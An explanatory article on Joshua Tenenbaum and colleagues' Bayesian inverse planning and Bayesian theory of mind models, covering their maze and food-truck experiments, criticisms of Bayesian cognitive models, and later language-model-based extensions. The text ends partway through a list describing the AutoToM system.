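# Joshua Tenenbaum's Bayesian inverse planning models of intuitive psychology

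## What is inverse planning, and how does it get from an action to a goal?

Inverse planning is a theory of how people work out what someone wants from what that person does. It is part of the study of intuitive psychology, the everyday, untaught understanding of other people's actions in terms of mental states such as desires and beliefs. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has developed the theory with various colleagues since the mid-2000s. They suppose that an observer has a rough model of how people plan and runs it backwards to infer what the agent, the person acting, would have to want for the action to make sense.

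Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may simply be erratic. Many other explanations also fit what she did, yet an onlooker usually finds one or two of them likely and effortlessly dismisses the rest as far-fetched. Vision poses the same kind of problem. Computer graphics calculates an image from a scene, while the visual system has to recover the scene from an image that many scenes could have produced. Similarly, planning goes from goals to actions, and an observer has to infer the goals from the actions.

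Chris Baker, the first author, came to MIT as a doctoral student to work on this. In his thesis, *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2012), he recalls that Tenenbaum and Rebecca Saxe set up a "Computational Mindreading Group" in his first semester. Saxe studies theory of mind, the use of intuitive psychology to infer mental states. The first version of the model dates from 2005, when Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe proposed the name "inverse planning" in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*.

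### Where the idea came from

People see minds in almost anything that moves in the right way. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 students a short film of two cardboard triangles and a disc moving near a box with a door, and asked them to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. All the others saw living beings, and 19 told a connected story, such as one about two men fighting over a girl. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later called this habit taking the "intentional stance", which means treating something as a rational agent and so expecting it to do what best serves its desires, given its beliefs.

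Babies seem to make sense of actions without thinking about the agent's mind. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, describe nine-month-olds who watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. Once the rectangle was gone, the babies looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across, which suggests that the needless jump surprised them. Csibra and Gergely's explanation uses only the action, a goal, the physical obstacles and the principle that an agent takes the most sensible way open to it. They call this the "teleological stance" and illustrate it with the riddle about why the chicken crossed the road. The answer "to get to the other side" mentions only the far side of the road, whereas "it wanted to be on the other side" would mention a desire. The 2009 model formalizes this simpler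 scheme. It assumes that the agent sees its whole surroundings, so its beliefs match the world. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) dropped that assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*.

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn to collect as much reward as possible. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) reversed its central problem by asking how to infer the reward an agent is pursuing from its optimal behaviour. As with the woman in the street, a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell's rule of thumb was to choose the reward function under which the observed behaviour most clearly beats the alternatives. Baker and colleagues (2005) replaced this rule with the observer's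 prior knowledge. They argued that people think of goals with some structure, such as reaching an object or reaching it by way of somewhere else, rather than arbitrary reward functions.

Dennett and the infant researchers already had the principle, but Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) object in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* that verbal accounts make predictions too coarse to compare in detail with people's judgements. In the thesis, Baker objects more sharply that to get a prediction from an informal theory, the theorist has to ask what the agent would naturally do, and answers using the same intuitions that the theory should explain. A computer program has no such intuitions, so it must calculate a number for every path in every maze, and any of these numbers can turn out to be wrong.

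### From a maze to a probability

Inverting planning first requires a model of planning. Baker and colleagues (2009) use a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard description of problems in which each choice affects the next. An MDP lists the possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent in each state, the effects of those actions, and their costs or rewards. The agent knows which state it is in. In golf, one of their examples, the state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball, and an action is a choice of club and shot. The effect is uncertain because shots go astray, and each stroke has a cost of 1.

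Their mazes are simpler. The state consists of the layout and the agent's square. The agent can stay put or step to any of the eight neighbouring squares, unless a wall is in the way, and every step succeeds. A step along a row or column costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. Standing still also costs 1, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. The costs stop when the agent reaches its goal, so the best plan is the shortest path.

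For each possible goal, a standard algorithm then works out how much the rest of the journey should cost from every square. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in square s: the cost of that step plus the expected cost of the remaining journey, with a minus sign in front. A flawless planner would always choose the action with the highest Q. Actual people hesitate and take wrong turnings, and the model allows for this with a softmax rule:

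P(a | s, goal, environment) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions available in that square, so the probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on differences in value between actions. If one move's value is 1 higher than another's, the agent is e^β times as likely to make it, which is 2.7 times at β = 1 and 7.4 times at β = 2. The agent moves at random when β = 0 and rarely leaves the best path when β is high.

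Bayes' rule turns the model round:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

Bayes' rule combines the likelihood, which is how probable the observed actions would be if the agent had a given goal, with the prior, which is how probable that goal was before the agent moved. The likelihood of a path is the product of the softmax probabilities of its steps. The model multiplies likelihood by prior for each candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. The result is the posterior, the probability of each goal given the observed actions.

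A small example shows the rule at work. A wall with a gap in it stands between an agent and two possible goals, A and B. The costs of the routes are:

| Goal | Around the wall | Through the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 |
| B | 12 | 10 |

The agent goes around. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat this as a single softmax choice between whole routes, although Baker and his co-authors apply the rule to each step. With β = 1, an agent bound for A goes around with probability e^−10 / (e^−10 + e^−11) = 0.73, and an agent bound for B does so with probability e^−12 / (e^−12 + e^−10) = 0.12. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of A is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12) = 0.86.

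If the gap is closed and the agent makes the same movement, the likelihood is 1 for both goals because the agent had no other way to go, so the probability of A stays at 0.50. In the first case, the observer learned something about the goal because the agent passed up a shortcut. A rule based only on the shape of the path could not distinguish the two cases, which is why the 2009 experiments include walls with and without gaps.

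The probability of A also depends on how reliable the agent is. At β = 0.1, the likelihoods are 0.52 for A and 0.45 for B, and the probability of A falls to 0.54, because an agent who often moves at random might have gone around the wall whatever its goal. The observer's priors matter too. If the observer had initially thought B four times as likely as A, the detour would have raised the probability of A only to 0.61, with β back at 1. With equal priors and the same β, a second detour by the same agent with the same goal would raise the probability of A from 0.86 to 0.97.

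Prediction needs one more step. The observer works out what the agent would do under each goal, and averages the answers, with the posterior probabilities as weights:

P(new actions | actions, environment) = Σ P(new actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | actions, environment)

The sum runs over the goals. In the example, the chance that the agent will go around the wall is 0.43 before the observer has seen anything and 0.65 after one detour. If a builder then fills the gap, the chance immediately becomes 1 because the model recomputes the agent's plan for the altered maze. Several earlier plan-recognition programs could not adjust in this way. Their designers either specified how likely each action was under each goal or had the program learn these probabilities from many examples, and Baker and colleagues point out that they don't carry over when the surroundings change unexpectedly.

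The inferred goal depends on which goals the prior allows. Any detour makes sense if the agent wanted to visit every spot along it. The 2005 model therefore allows an agent to have a stopping point on the way to its goal, but gives such complex goals a low prior probability, so it takes substantial evidence to make them credible. Baker and colleagues tested this with sixteen observers, who watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese four times from different starting places. Every run passed through the same unmarked spot in the middle of the box. The spot was roughly on the direct route in some sets of runs, while in others the mouse went out of its way to reach it. Logic alone can't settle whether the mouse meant to go there, since all the runs fit either explanation. Observers at first expected the mouse to take a direct path from a new starting place, but with each further detour they grew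 more confident that it would go through the spot again.

That is what a Bayesian observer would do, and it is evidence against the idea that people simply deduce a goal from the principle of rationality. It is weak evidence for Bayes' rule in particular, because almost any way of adding up evidence would produce a rising curve. A stricter test must check whether the model correctly predicts the size of each shift across many paths and layouts.

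### What the models claim

The MDP and the softmax rule describe what the observer expects of agents. The observer may be wrong, so the model doesn't require people to be rational. Baker calls theory of mind a kind of "intuitive economics", and says that people explain an action by finding the mental states that make it look most rational. Baker and colleagues (2009) compare theory of mind with intuitive physics, where people's ideas about how objects move are sometimes simpler than the real motion. The assumption that people plan rationally might be a similar simplification, good enough for everyday use. It might also be close to the truth in mazes, since people find their way around rather well.

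Inverse planning models set out the best inference that an observer could draw from certain assumptions, and researchers then test how close people come to it. The models don't describe the steps that the brain goes through. In the vision scientist David Marr's terms, they address what a system computes and why, rather than which procedure it follows or how its physical parts carry that procedure out. The program lists every possible goal and solves a separate planning problem for each, which is feasible in a small maze but not in a city. A brain could reach much the same judgements by some shortcut, and a good match between model and people would not reveal which one. Baker and colleagues suggest that people interpret others' plans with the same sort of mental machinery they use to make their own, but that is a further hypothesis, which their maze experiments did not test.

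The suggestion bears on an old dispute between "theory" and "simulation" accounts of mind-reading. Theory accounts hold that people apply general principles about how minds work to the case in hand. Simulation accounts hold that the observer needs no such principles. She imagines herself in the agent's place, lets her own planning run, and sees which goal would have made her act that way. Baker and colleagues conclude that their equations are compatible with both accounts. The likelihood P(actions | goal, environment) could come from the observer's general knowledge of agents or from her own planner, and Bayes' rule would invert it in the same way. Inverse planning still looks like a theory account, since Baker and colleagues say that they set out partly to formalize an intuitive theory of mind, and Saxe had already argued in print against simulation.

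By 2012 Baker had added another possibility, that people learn from long experience which actions tend to go with which goals. He doubted that this could be the whole story, because such experience would give only vague predictions in unfamiliar situations, and because there are too many combinations of beliefs and desires to learn one by one. Against simulation, he cited Saxe's argument that people often expect others to behave more rationally than anyone does, whereas an observer who consulted her own planning should expect others to make her own mistakes. Mazes are a poor way to test this, since people may both plan well in them and expect others to. In 2009 Baker and colleagues proposed a direct test, which was to measure how observers themselves plan in some setting, invert that behaviour instead of the rational model, and see whether the result predicts how they interpret other people.

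## How well does the 2009 model predict which goal people infer?

For the stricter test, Baker and colleagues collected numerical judgements about many paths in many mazes and compared them with the predictions of four models. All four use the same planner and differ only in the goals the agent can have.

- M1 gives the agent one goal, which it pursues until it gets there. On this model, the woman who turns back in the street can only be walking erratically.
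- M2 lets the goal change. After each step the agent picks its goal afresh with a small probability, γ, so the woman may have changed her mind.
- M3 allows a subgoal on the way to the final goal, such as a letterbox.
- H is a rule of thumb: the goal is probably whatever the agent last moved toward.

Other psychologists had proposed rules like H to explain how people recognise intentions from movement alone. Baker and his co-authors wrote H as M2 with γ = 1, which means the agent picks its goal afresh after every step, so only the latest step is evidence of its present goal. This is a generous version of the rule, because H still uses the planner to compute which way round a wall leads to each goal. Comparing M2 with H therefore tests whether people add up evidence along the whole path, but not whether they could infer goals without thinking about plans at all.

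### Three experiments

In Experiment 1, sixteen people from MIT's pool of volunteers watched 99 short animations of a circle moving through a grid 17 squares wide and nine high. The instructions described the circles as intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal marked A, B or C. A and B were always in the two right-hand corners, while C's position varied between layouts. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, either solid or with a gap. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants then chose the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it.

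To score a model, the researchers fitted its parameters to part of the data and correlated its predictions with people's average judgements on the rest. They repeated this on many random samples. A perfect match would give this cross-validated correlation a value of 1. The scores for all three experiments were:

| Model | Experiment 1: present goal | Experiment 2: earlier goal | Experiment 3: next path |
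|---|---|---|---|
| M1, one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2, changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3, subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H, last movement | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

H does almost as well as M2 in Experiment 1. The difference is only 0.01, though statistically significant (p = 0.032). Most paths headed fairly directly for one goal, and all four models gave similar answers on those. The evidence against H in this experiment comes from a small group of trials in which the wall had a gap and the animation stopped at the tenth or eleventh step.

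By the tenth step the agent was past the wall, and its latest moves suited A and B equally well. Its earlier moves suited A better, because it had gone around the wall instead of taking the shortcut to B. At the eleventh step the agent either continued in a direction that suited both goals or turned toward B.

A simplified calculation with only two goals shows how the models differ. Suppose that the detour has raised the probability of A to 0.86, as in the earlier example. The agent then takes one more step, which either suits both goals equally or is five times as likely if the agent is bound for B. The probability of A becomes:

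| Model | After a step that suits both goals | After a step toward B |
|---|---|---|
| M1 (γ = 0) | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| M2 (γ = 0.25) | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| H (γ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.17 |

People's answers matched the pattern predicted by M2. They rated A nearly twice as likely as B while the latest moves were ambiguous, and they switched to B as soon as the agent turned toward it. H did not predict the preference for A, and all of its large errors in Experiment 1 came from this group of trials. M1 did not predict the switch. It can explain a detour only as noise, so it fitted people's answers best when it assumed a very unreliable agent (β = 0.5, compared with 2 for M2). Under that assumption, one clear step toward B is only weak evidence that B is the goal. M3's predictions shifted toward B, but less than people's answers did.

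Experiment 2 used the same paths. Sixteen people watched each one to its end, then judged which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point marked with a red cross. There were 95 such judgements. M1 and M3 hold the goal constant, so they predict the same answer for every point on a path and cannot explain why people's answers varied. M2 again did a little better than H. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favoured both M2 and H, because asking what goal the alien had in mind earlier suggests that the goal could have been different then.

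Twenty-three people in Experiment 3 watched an alien travel to a single visible goal up to four times. After each trip, they saw two possible paths from a new starting place, one direct and one through a possible subgoal, and rated which the alien was more likely to take next. The eight versions of the task differed in whether the earlier trips were direct, whether there was a wall, and how far out of the way the subgoal was.

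When the alien had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through the subgoal, people came to expect it to stop there, and longer detours strengthened this expectation. M3 reproduced these learning curves closely, while M1 always predicted the direct path. The researchers had to extend M2 and H to make predictions here, and both extended models treated each detour as a change of goal and so predicted further changes at random.

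One result also counts against a simpler explanation, that people expect an agent to return to any place all its earlier paths shared. When there was a wall, even the direct paths shared a spot on the way round it, but people did not infer a subgoal there, presumably because the wall already explained the alien's route. Experiment 3 is therefore much stronger evidence against H than the narrow margins in the other two experiments, although M2 does just as badly on it.

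### Can a flexible prior fit anything?

M2 predicts people's judgments best in two of the three experiments, and M3 does in the other. If researchers can switch to a new set of goals whenever the old one fails, a high correlation is fairly weak evidence for the model.

Baker and colleagues suggest that people may have worked out which kind of goal the aliens had. To check this, they calculated how probable the aliens' paths were under each model, without using people's judgements. The paths were most probable under M2 in Experiments 1 and 2, and under M3 in Experiment 3. In Experiment 1, the log probability was −641.9 under M2 and −651.6 under M3, while in Experiment 3 it was −294.3 under M2 and −236.5 under M3. In each experiment, the model that best explained the aliens' behaviour also best predicted people's judgements.

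In all three experiments, the model that made the paths most probable also predicted people best, but the lower rankings do not match. In Experiment 1, H made the paths less probable than any other model did (−778.5), yet it came second in predicting people. In Experiment 2, M3 came second in explaining the paths but was barely better than M1 at predicting people. The first two experiments also use the same paths, so the three successes are not fully independent. The calculation gives a principled way to choose among the four models, but the researchers decided which four to consider.

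M2's best-fitting parameters also differed between experiments, from β = 2 and γ = 0.25 in Experiment 1 to β = 0.5 and γ = 0.65 in Experiment 2. People in the second experiment seemed to see the aliens taking the same paths as more erratic and more likely to change goals. The researchers point out that the second task was harder, and that its instructions said scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the results. The difference is less worrying because a fairly wide range of values fitted almost as well as the best ones in each experiment.

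Bayesian models throughout psychology have drawn similar complaints. In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that such models have enough adjustable assumptions to fit almost any result. In 2013 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis made the case in detail in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, taking several of their examples from Tenenbaum's work.

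One of Marcus and Davis's criticisms is that researchers pick tasks at which people happen to do well. Tenenbaum and two colleagues found that people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall much as if they knew Newtonian physics but saw the blocks slightly inaccurately. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to a balance beam, which involves the same physics. The model predicted that people would always get the answer right, but many adults get it wrong.

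The other charge is that researchers choose priors after the fact. In one study, Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths told people the line number of a friend's favourite line of poetry and asked how long the poem was. Their model assumed that a favourite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in the poem. Marcus and Davis checked a collection of favourite passages and found that most were first or last lines. When they put this into the model, its predictions no longer resembled people's answers. They concluded that a good fit means little without independent evidence of what people assume.

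This second charge applies only partly to the maze experiments, because the instructions for Experiment 1 told participants which goals to consider. However, nobody separately measured how fickle or careless participants took the aliens to be. The charge about tasks has more force, since people are good at getting around a room. Marcus and Davis also list biases in how people explain behaviour among the findings that fit Bayesian models poorly. The best-known is the tendency to attribute to someone's character what their situation forced them to do. In the maze experiments, by contrast, participants made sensible allowance for the walls.

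Goodman, Frank and colleagues, including Tenenbaum, replied in *Relevant and Robust* (2015) that their models of communication had always used the softmax rule, which Marcus and Davis had called an arbitrary choice. They also wrote that "an optimal analysis is not the optimal analysis", meaning that a model can be optimal given its assumptions without being the only one that is. Marcus and Davis responded in *Still searching for principles*, where they conceded the point about softmax but listed Bayesian models of other abilities that used different rules. Some of these models assume that people always choose the best option, others assume that people choose each option as often as it is likely to be right, and no general principle determines which rule applies.

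Softmax lets inverse planning models allow for an agent's mistakes. If the observer expected the agent always to take the best action, a single wasted step would permanently rule out the true goal. But softmax is only one way to allow for mistakes. A more demanding test of the model would be to measure people's assumptions in one task, fix the parameters, and predict their judgements in another.

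### Could a brain do the calculation?

Mark Blokpoel notes in *How action understanding can be rational, Bayesian and tractable* (2010) that Baker and his co-authors formalized inverse planning precisely, so mathematicians can work out how hard the calculation is. In Experiment 3, the goal and subgoal in M3 could each be on any square of a 17-by-8 grid, which makes about 18,000 combinations. A second subgoal would raise the number to about 2.5 million, yet people recognize goals within seconds in far richer surroundings.

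Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, treat inverse planning as an NP-hard problem, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as the problem grows. Approximate Bayesian inference is also NP-hard in general, so defenders who make the usual argument that the brain only approximates the right answer still have to explain which shortcut people use and why it works in the situations they meet. Blokpoel and his co-authors look for limits on everyday situations that would make the inference manageable. A hard problem can become easy if one part of it stays small, such as the number of goals worth considering.

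In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, including Tenenbaum, modeled an agent that plans only a few steps ahead, carries out those steps, and then plans again. An observer who expects this can follow the agent's planning as it happens, without first working out the best action in every possible situation.

The agent in this model searches through possible future states until it reaches a goal or uses up a limited budget of thought, which varies at random. It tends to examine promising states first:

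P(examine state s) ∝ exp(−(c(s) + h(s, goal)) / noise)

Here c(s) is the cost of reaching the state, and h(s, goal) is a rough estimate of the cost of getting from there to the goal. The randomness is now in the agent's planning instead of in a softmax choice of actions. The observer keeps a collection of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. As the agent moves, the observer gives more weight to hypotheses that fit its actions and less to the others. The observer only needs to extend a plan when the agent reaches the end of it or enters a state the plan does not cover.

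Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared a new method with an exhaustive softmax model on a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, which has about 100,000 states. An agent in a maze wants one of three gems, some of which are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The exhaustive model took 3,326 seconds of preparatory calculation, while the new method took 3.3 seconds. Three-quarters of the way through a path, the exhaustive model still did no better than guessing, while the new method ranked the right gem first in 74% of cases. In a taxi problem with only 125 states, the exhaustive model did better at the same stage, with 92% against 67%.

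### Agents who make mistakes

Limited planning also addresses a different weakness of softmax, which describes many human errors badly. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares a person who takes one step out of the house before turning back for the keys with one who gets as far as the bus stop. Softmax treats every step toward the bus stop as a separate slip, although the person made only one mistake, forgetting the keys. If each slip had a one in ten chance, ten in a row would have a chance of one in ten billion.

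People's real planning mistakes matter here only if observers take them into account. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran a pilot study in which eight people judged ten paths through the gem puzzle, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the limited-planning model and at 0.51 with a softmax model, even though the softmax model was given the paths in advance. The biggest difference came when an agent turned back, which people took as strong evidence that it wanted something else, whereas a softmax model readily attributes a reversal to noise.

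Alanqary and colleagues, again with Tenenbaum, followed this with two larger experiments. Their model also lets the agent make a clumsy move or briefly mistake its goal for a similar one. In the gem puzzle, 18 people watched agents on 16 paths. On one path, two doors stood between the agent and the red gem, and the agent used its only key on the first, so it could no longer reach the gem. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. The softmax model's inference shifted toward the yellow gem, because that was the only one the agent could still reach. Across all the paths, people's judgements correlated with the full model's at 0.87.

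In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it built "paer", they inferred that it was trying to spell "pear". The softmax model rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach. The full model's overall correlation with people's judgments was 0.86.

These correlations are lower than those of 2009, but the two sets are not comparable because the tasks are harder and Alanqary and colleagues fitted their models to the same judgements they used to score them. The full model had more adjustable parameters than softmax, but it performed better over most of the settings they tried. Modelling the planner helped mainly when a mistake had lasting consequences. Softmax did slightly better when the agent in the gem puzzle had merely made a false step, and it did surprisingly well on poor plans in the block task, probably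 because the agent corrected them within a move or two.

People could infer an agent's goal despite a mistake without understanding the mistake. When asked afterwards, 81% of participants in the gem puzzle and 70% in the block task noticed that an agent had made a mistake, but they correctly identified clumsy moves only 20% of the time.

In all these experiments, the observer knows the possible goals from the start. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), which comes from the same line of work, examines how people come up with plausible goals. Its model uses the agent's actions so far to suggest candidates, much as a few stacked letters bring certain words to mind, and applies inverse planning only to those candidates. This avoids a search through every possible goal. It also allows for errors that such a search would prevent, because a misleading start can keep the right goal from coming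 to mind.

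## How can a model infer what someone believes and has seen?

The agents in the mazes could see every wall and goal, so observers only had to work out what the agents wanted. In daily life, people also have to work out what someone knows. In 2017 Baker and colleagues extended inverse planning to beliefs and percepts (what the agent sees from where it stands). They called the model Bayesian theory of mind (BToM) and tested it with scenes of a hungry student on a university campus.

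Three food trucks visit a campus, selling Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food. There are only two parking spots, and one may be empty. When a student leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best, though the Mexican truck never appeared, and Lebanese food least. They also judged that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building.

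A simplified count shows how they could reach this conclusion. The student could rank the trucks in six ways, and he could expect the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing in the far spot, which makes 18 combinations. If he is sure of what he expects and always heads for his favorite among the trucks he thinks are there, his walking past the Korean truck rules out all but six combinations. In three he expects the Lebanese truck and prefers it to the Korean one, and in the other three he expects the Mexican truck and prefers that. He then sees the Lebanese truck and turns back, so he must like Korean food better than Lebanese. Only one of the six combinations fits, in which he ranks Mexican first and Lebanese last and expected the Mexican truck. If the far spot had been empty, his turning back would have ruled out nothing more, because the Korean truck would have been his only choice.

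The 2009 model cannot make this inference because it assumes that the agent knows where everything is. If the student knew that the Mexican truck was absent, his liking for it could not affect his route. He would also know about the Lebanese truck before he set off, so seeing it could not make him turn back. The model has to treat his walk around the building as an error or, if goals can change, as a random change of goal.

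### An agent that has to look

BToM replaces the MDP with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the world and acts on its beliefs about the rest. A belief here is a set of probabilities, one for each possible arrangement of the trucks. The observer inverts this richer model with Bayes' rule. For a single action, the formula is:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B1, D) × Pr(B1 | P, B0) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B0, D, S)

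A is the action, D the student's desires, P his percept and S the situation, which includes his position and the trucks'. B stands for his beliefs before (B0) and after (B1) he looks. On the right-hand side, from last to first:

- Pr(B0, D, S) is the observer's prior. Baker and colleagues spread it roughly evenly over a grid of possible beliefs and desires.
- Pr(P | S) is what the student should see from where he stands. At the office door, the Korean truck is in his line of sight and the far spot is not.
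- Pr(B1 | P, B0) is how he should update his beliefs. He may have thought the Mexican truck 70% likely to be in the far spot, but once he sees the Lebanese truck there, that falls to zero.
- Pr(A | B1, D) is how likely he is to take the action, given what he now believes and wants. The model calculates the expected utility of each action, which is the reward he can expect minus the cost of walking, and applies the softmax rule.

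As the student walks on, the model repeats the calculation, and each updated belief becomes the starting belief for the next step.

In the last of these terms, a stronger desire can make up for a weaker belief. Suppose Korean food is worth 20 to the student, each step subtracts 1, and the Korean truck is five steps away. Going straight there gains him 15. The far spot is 15 steps away, and looking there before coming back to the Korean truck takes 25 steps in all. If Mexican food is worth 50 to him, looking is worthwhile only when he thinks the Mexican truck is more than 50% likely to be there. If it is worth 90, a 25% chance is enough. An observer cannot tell from the walk alone whether he was fairly confident or just very keen. When they published a first version of the model in 2011, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum made the same point with the example of a student who crosses the campus to a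 locked library. He may have thought it was open, or needed a book so badly that a slim chance was worth the trip.

### The food-truck experiments

In Experiment 1, sixteen people from MIT's volunteer pool watched short animations that varied the trucks, buildings, starting point and route. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the far spot. The analysis covers 73 scenarios.

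In Experiment 2, 176 online participants inferred the locations of three food carts, A, B and C, from an agent's search. They could not see into the three places where the carts stood, but they knew that the agent preferred A to B and B to C, and that A or B might be closed. In one scenario, the agent looked into the north hall, went on to the west hall, and then returned north to eat. Participants overwhelmingly concluded that B was in the north, A in the west and C in the east. Only this arrangement explains the path. The agent passed up B in the hope of finding A, found A closed, and had no reason to check the east. The experiment used 19 such paths, some incomplete, and participants rated six possible arrangements for each.

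Baker and colleagues compared BToM with three simpler models. In TrueBelief, the agent knows the whole world, as in 2009. In NoCost, walking is free, so a long detour does not suggest that the agent expected much at the end of it. MotionHeuristic has no minds in it at all. It converts movement toward or away from a spot directly into a rating, using weights that the researchers fitted to people's answers. The cross-validated correlations with people's average judgements were:

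| Model | Experiment 1: desires | Experiment 1: beliefs | Experiment 2: cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief and NoCost predict desires moderately well, since people usually walk toward what they want, but neither predicts the belief ratings. Both are also less accurate on desires than the full model, even though they differ from it only in how they treat beliefs or costs. This supports the claim that people work out beliefs and desires together. The 2011 paper tested another simplified model, in which the agent had beliefs but never updated them. On the completed paths, it scored 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs, against 0.90 and 0.76 for the full model.

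BToM also matched some fine distinctions in people's judgments. In the incomplete animations, the student paused for one frame as the far spot came into view, and the animation ended there. If a truck was there, people took the pause as weak evidence that it was not the one he had hoped for. If the spot was empty, they inferred nothing from the pause about which truck he wanted. The model produced the same pattern without a built-in rule about pauses.

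The motion heuristic predicts beliefs in Experiment 1 as well as BToM does, so those ratings alone are not evidence that people were using a model of the student's mind. Baker and colleagues reply that the heuristic's predictions fall into two clusters, with little variation within either, and that it does worst of all on desires. It also has to be refitted for each task, with ten weights in Experiment 1 and 48 new ones in Experiment 2. Even with these, it scored only 0.61 in Experiment 2, and that score is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.83, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 for BToM. BToM's β also changed between experiments, from 2.5 to 1.5, but the rest of the model stayed the same.

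The 0.91 correlation for desires is less impressive than 73 scenarios would suggest, because the scenarios fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" or "looks, then comes back", and people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had no detectable relation to the ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). In effect, the model correctly predicted 21 average ratings, one for each of three trucks in each of seven types. The belief ratings did vary with the layout, and the model predicted some of that variation (a partial correlation of 0.28).

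The analysis leaves out five more scenarios because the model could not explain the student's route as rational. In these, he went round the left side of the building to look behind it when the right side was closer, which made no sense whatever he believed or wanted. In the 2011 version, these scenarios produced most of the largest mismatches between the model's inferences and people's. Leaving them out is fair in a test of how people interpret sensible behaviour. But people do take odd routes, and onlookers still interpret them, so the later work on imperfect planners is relevant here too.

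The researchers note that BToM does not cover beliefs about other people's beliefs, such as what Harold thinks Julie wants him to think, or the explicit goal of finding something out. Many people would say that the student went round the building to see what was there. BToM has no such goal, although it often produces the same behaviour. For example, if the building had a window near the office, the model would in some cases predict that the student goes to look through it first. The participants were all adults, so the experiments do not show at what age children can make these inferences. As with the 2009 model, people might reach the same answers by a shortcut, such as settling on a likely desire first and then using it to work out the belief.

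### Handing the modelling to a language model

To apply BToM to a scene, a researcher has to specify every object, action and possible belief by hand. This is manageable for a scene with two parking spots but not for an ordinary kitchen. Since about 2023, several groups have used language models for part of this work. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

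*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, including Tenenbaum, 2024) introduced an early example, BIP-ALM, along with a test of 600 questions about people looking for things in a simulated home. In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass without taking it and seems to be heading for some cabinets or the microwave. The text mentions a cupcake in the microwave. BIP-ALM has to infer whether she wants the cupcake or the wine glass. It converts the video and text into one list of facts. A small language model then estimates how likely each of her actions would be if each answer were true, and BIP-ALM combines the estimates using Bayes' rule.

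BIP-ALM answered 76.7% of the questions correctly, and people answered 93.0%. OpenAI's GPT-4V, working alone, scored 44.0%, which is worse than guessing between two options. GPT-4V was right 94% of the time when the person's belief was true but only 13% of the time when it was false, so it seems to have confused what the person thought was there with what was there. The comparison favours BIP-ALM somewhat, because its language model was trained on a thousand videos from the same simulator. However, Jin and colleagues report that even without this training, small language models inside BIP-ALM did better than GPT-4 alone.

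BIP-ALM's designers still had to decide in advance which mental states mattered. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automated that decision too. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model extracts the events, actions and remarks from a story and puts them in order.
2. It proposes the smallest set of mental states that might answer the question, starting from the last moment of the story.
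3. It suggests a few possible values for each one, such as "she thinks the roses are fresh", and the system discards the implausible ones.
4. It estimates the separate probabilities, such as how likely the action is given the belief and the goal, and the system combines them by Bayes' rule.
5. If the answer is still too uncertain, the system adds another mental state or an earlier moment and calculates again.

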